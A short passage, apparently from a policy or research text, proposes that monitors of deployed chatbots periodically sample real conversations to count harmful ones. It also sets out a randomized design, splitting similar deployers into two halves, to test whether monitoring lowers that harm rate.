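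A company could fix every reported fault while its product did more harm overall, because new versions bring new faults. Monitors would therefore also need to draw a random sample of real conversations every few months and count the harmful ones. To test whether monitoring lowers that rate, they could randomly split a group of similar deployers in half and measure both halves from the beginning, but at first report their findings to only one half, except in emergencies. This design would suit chatbots in shops, because there are thousands of them, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models.
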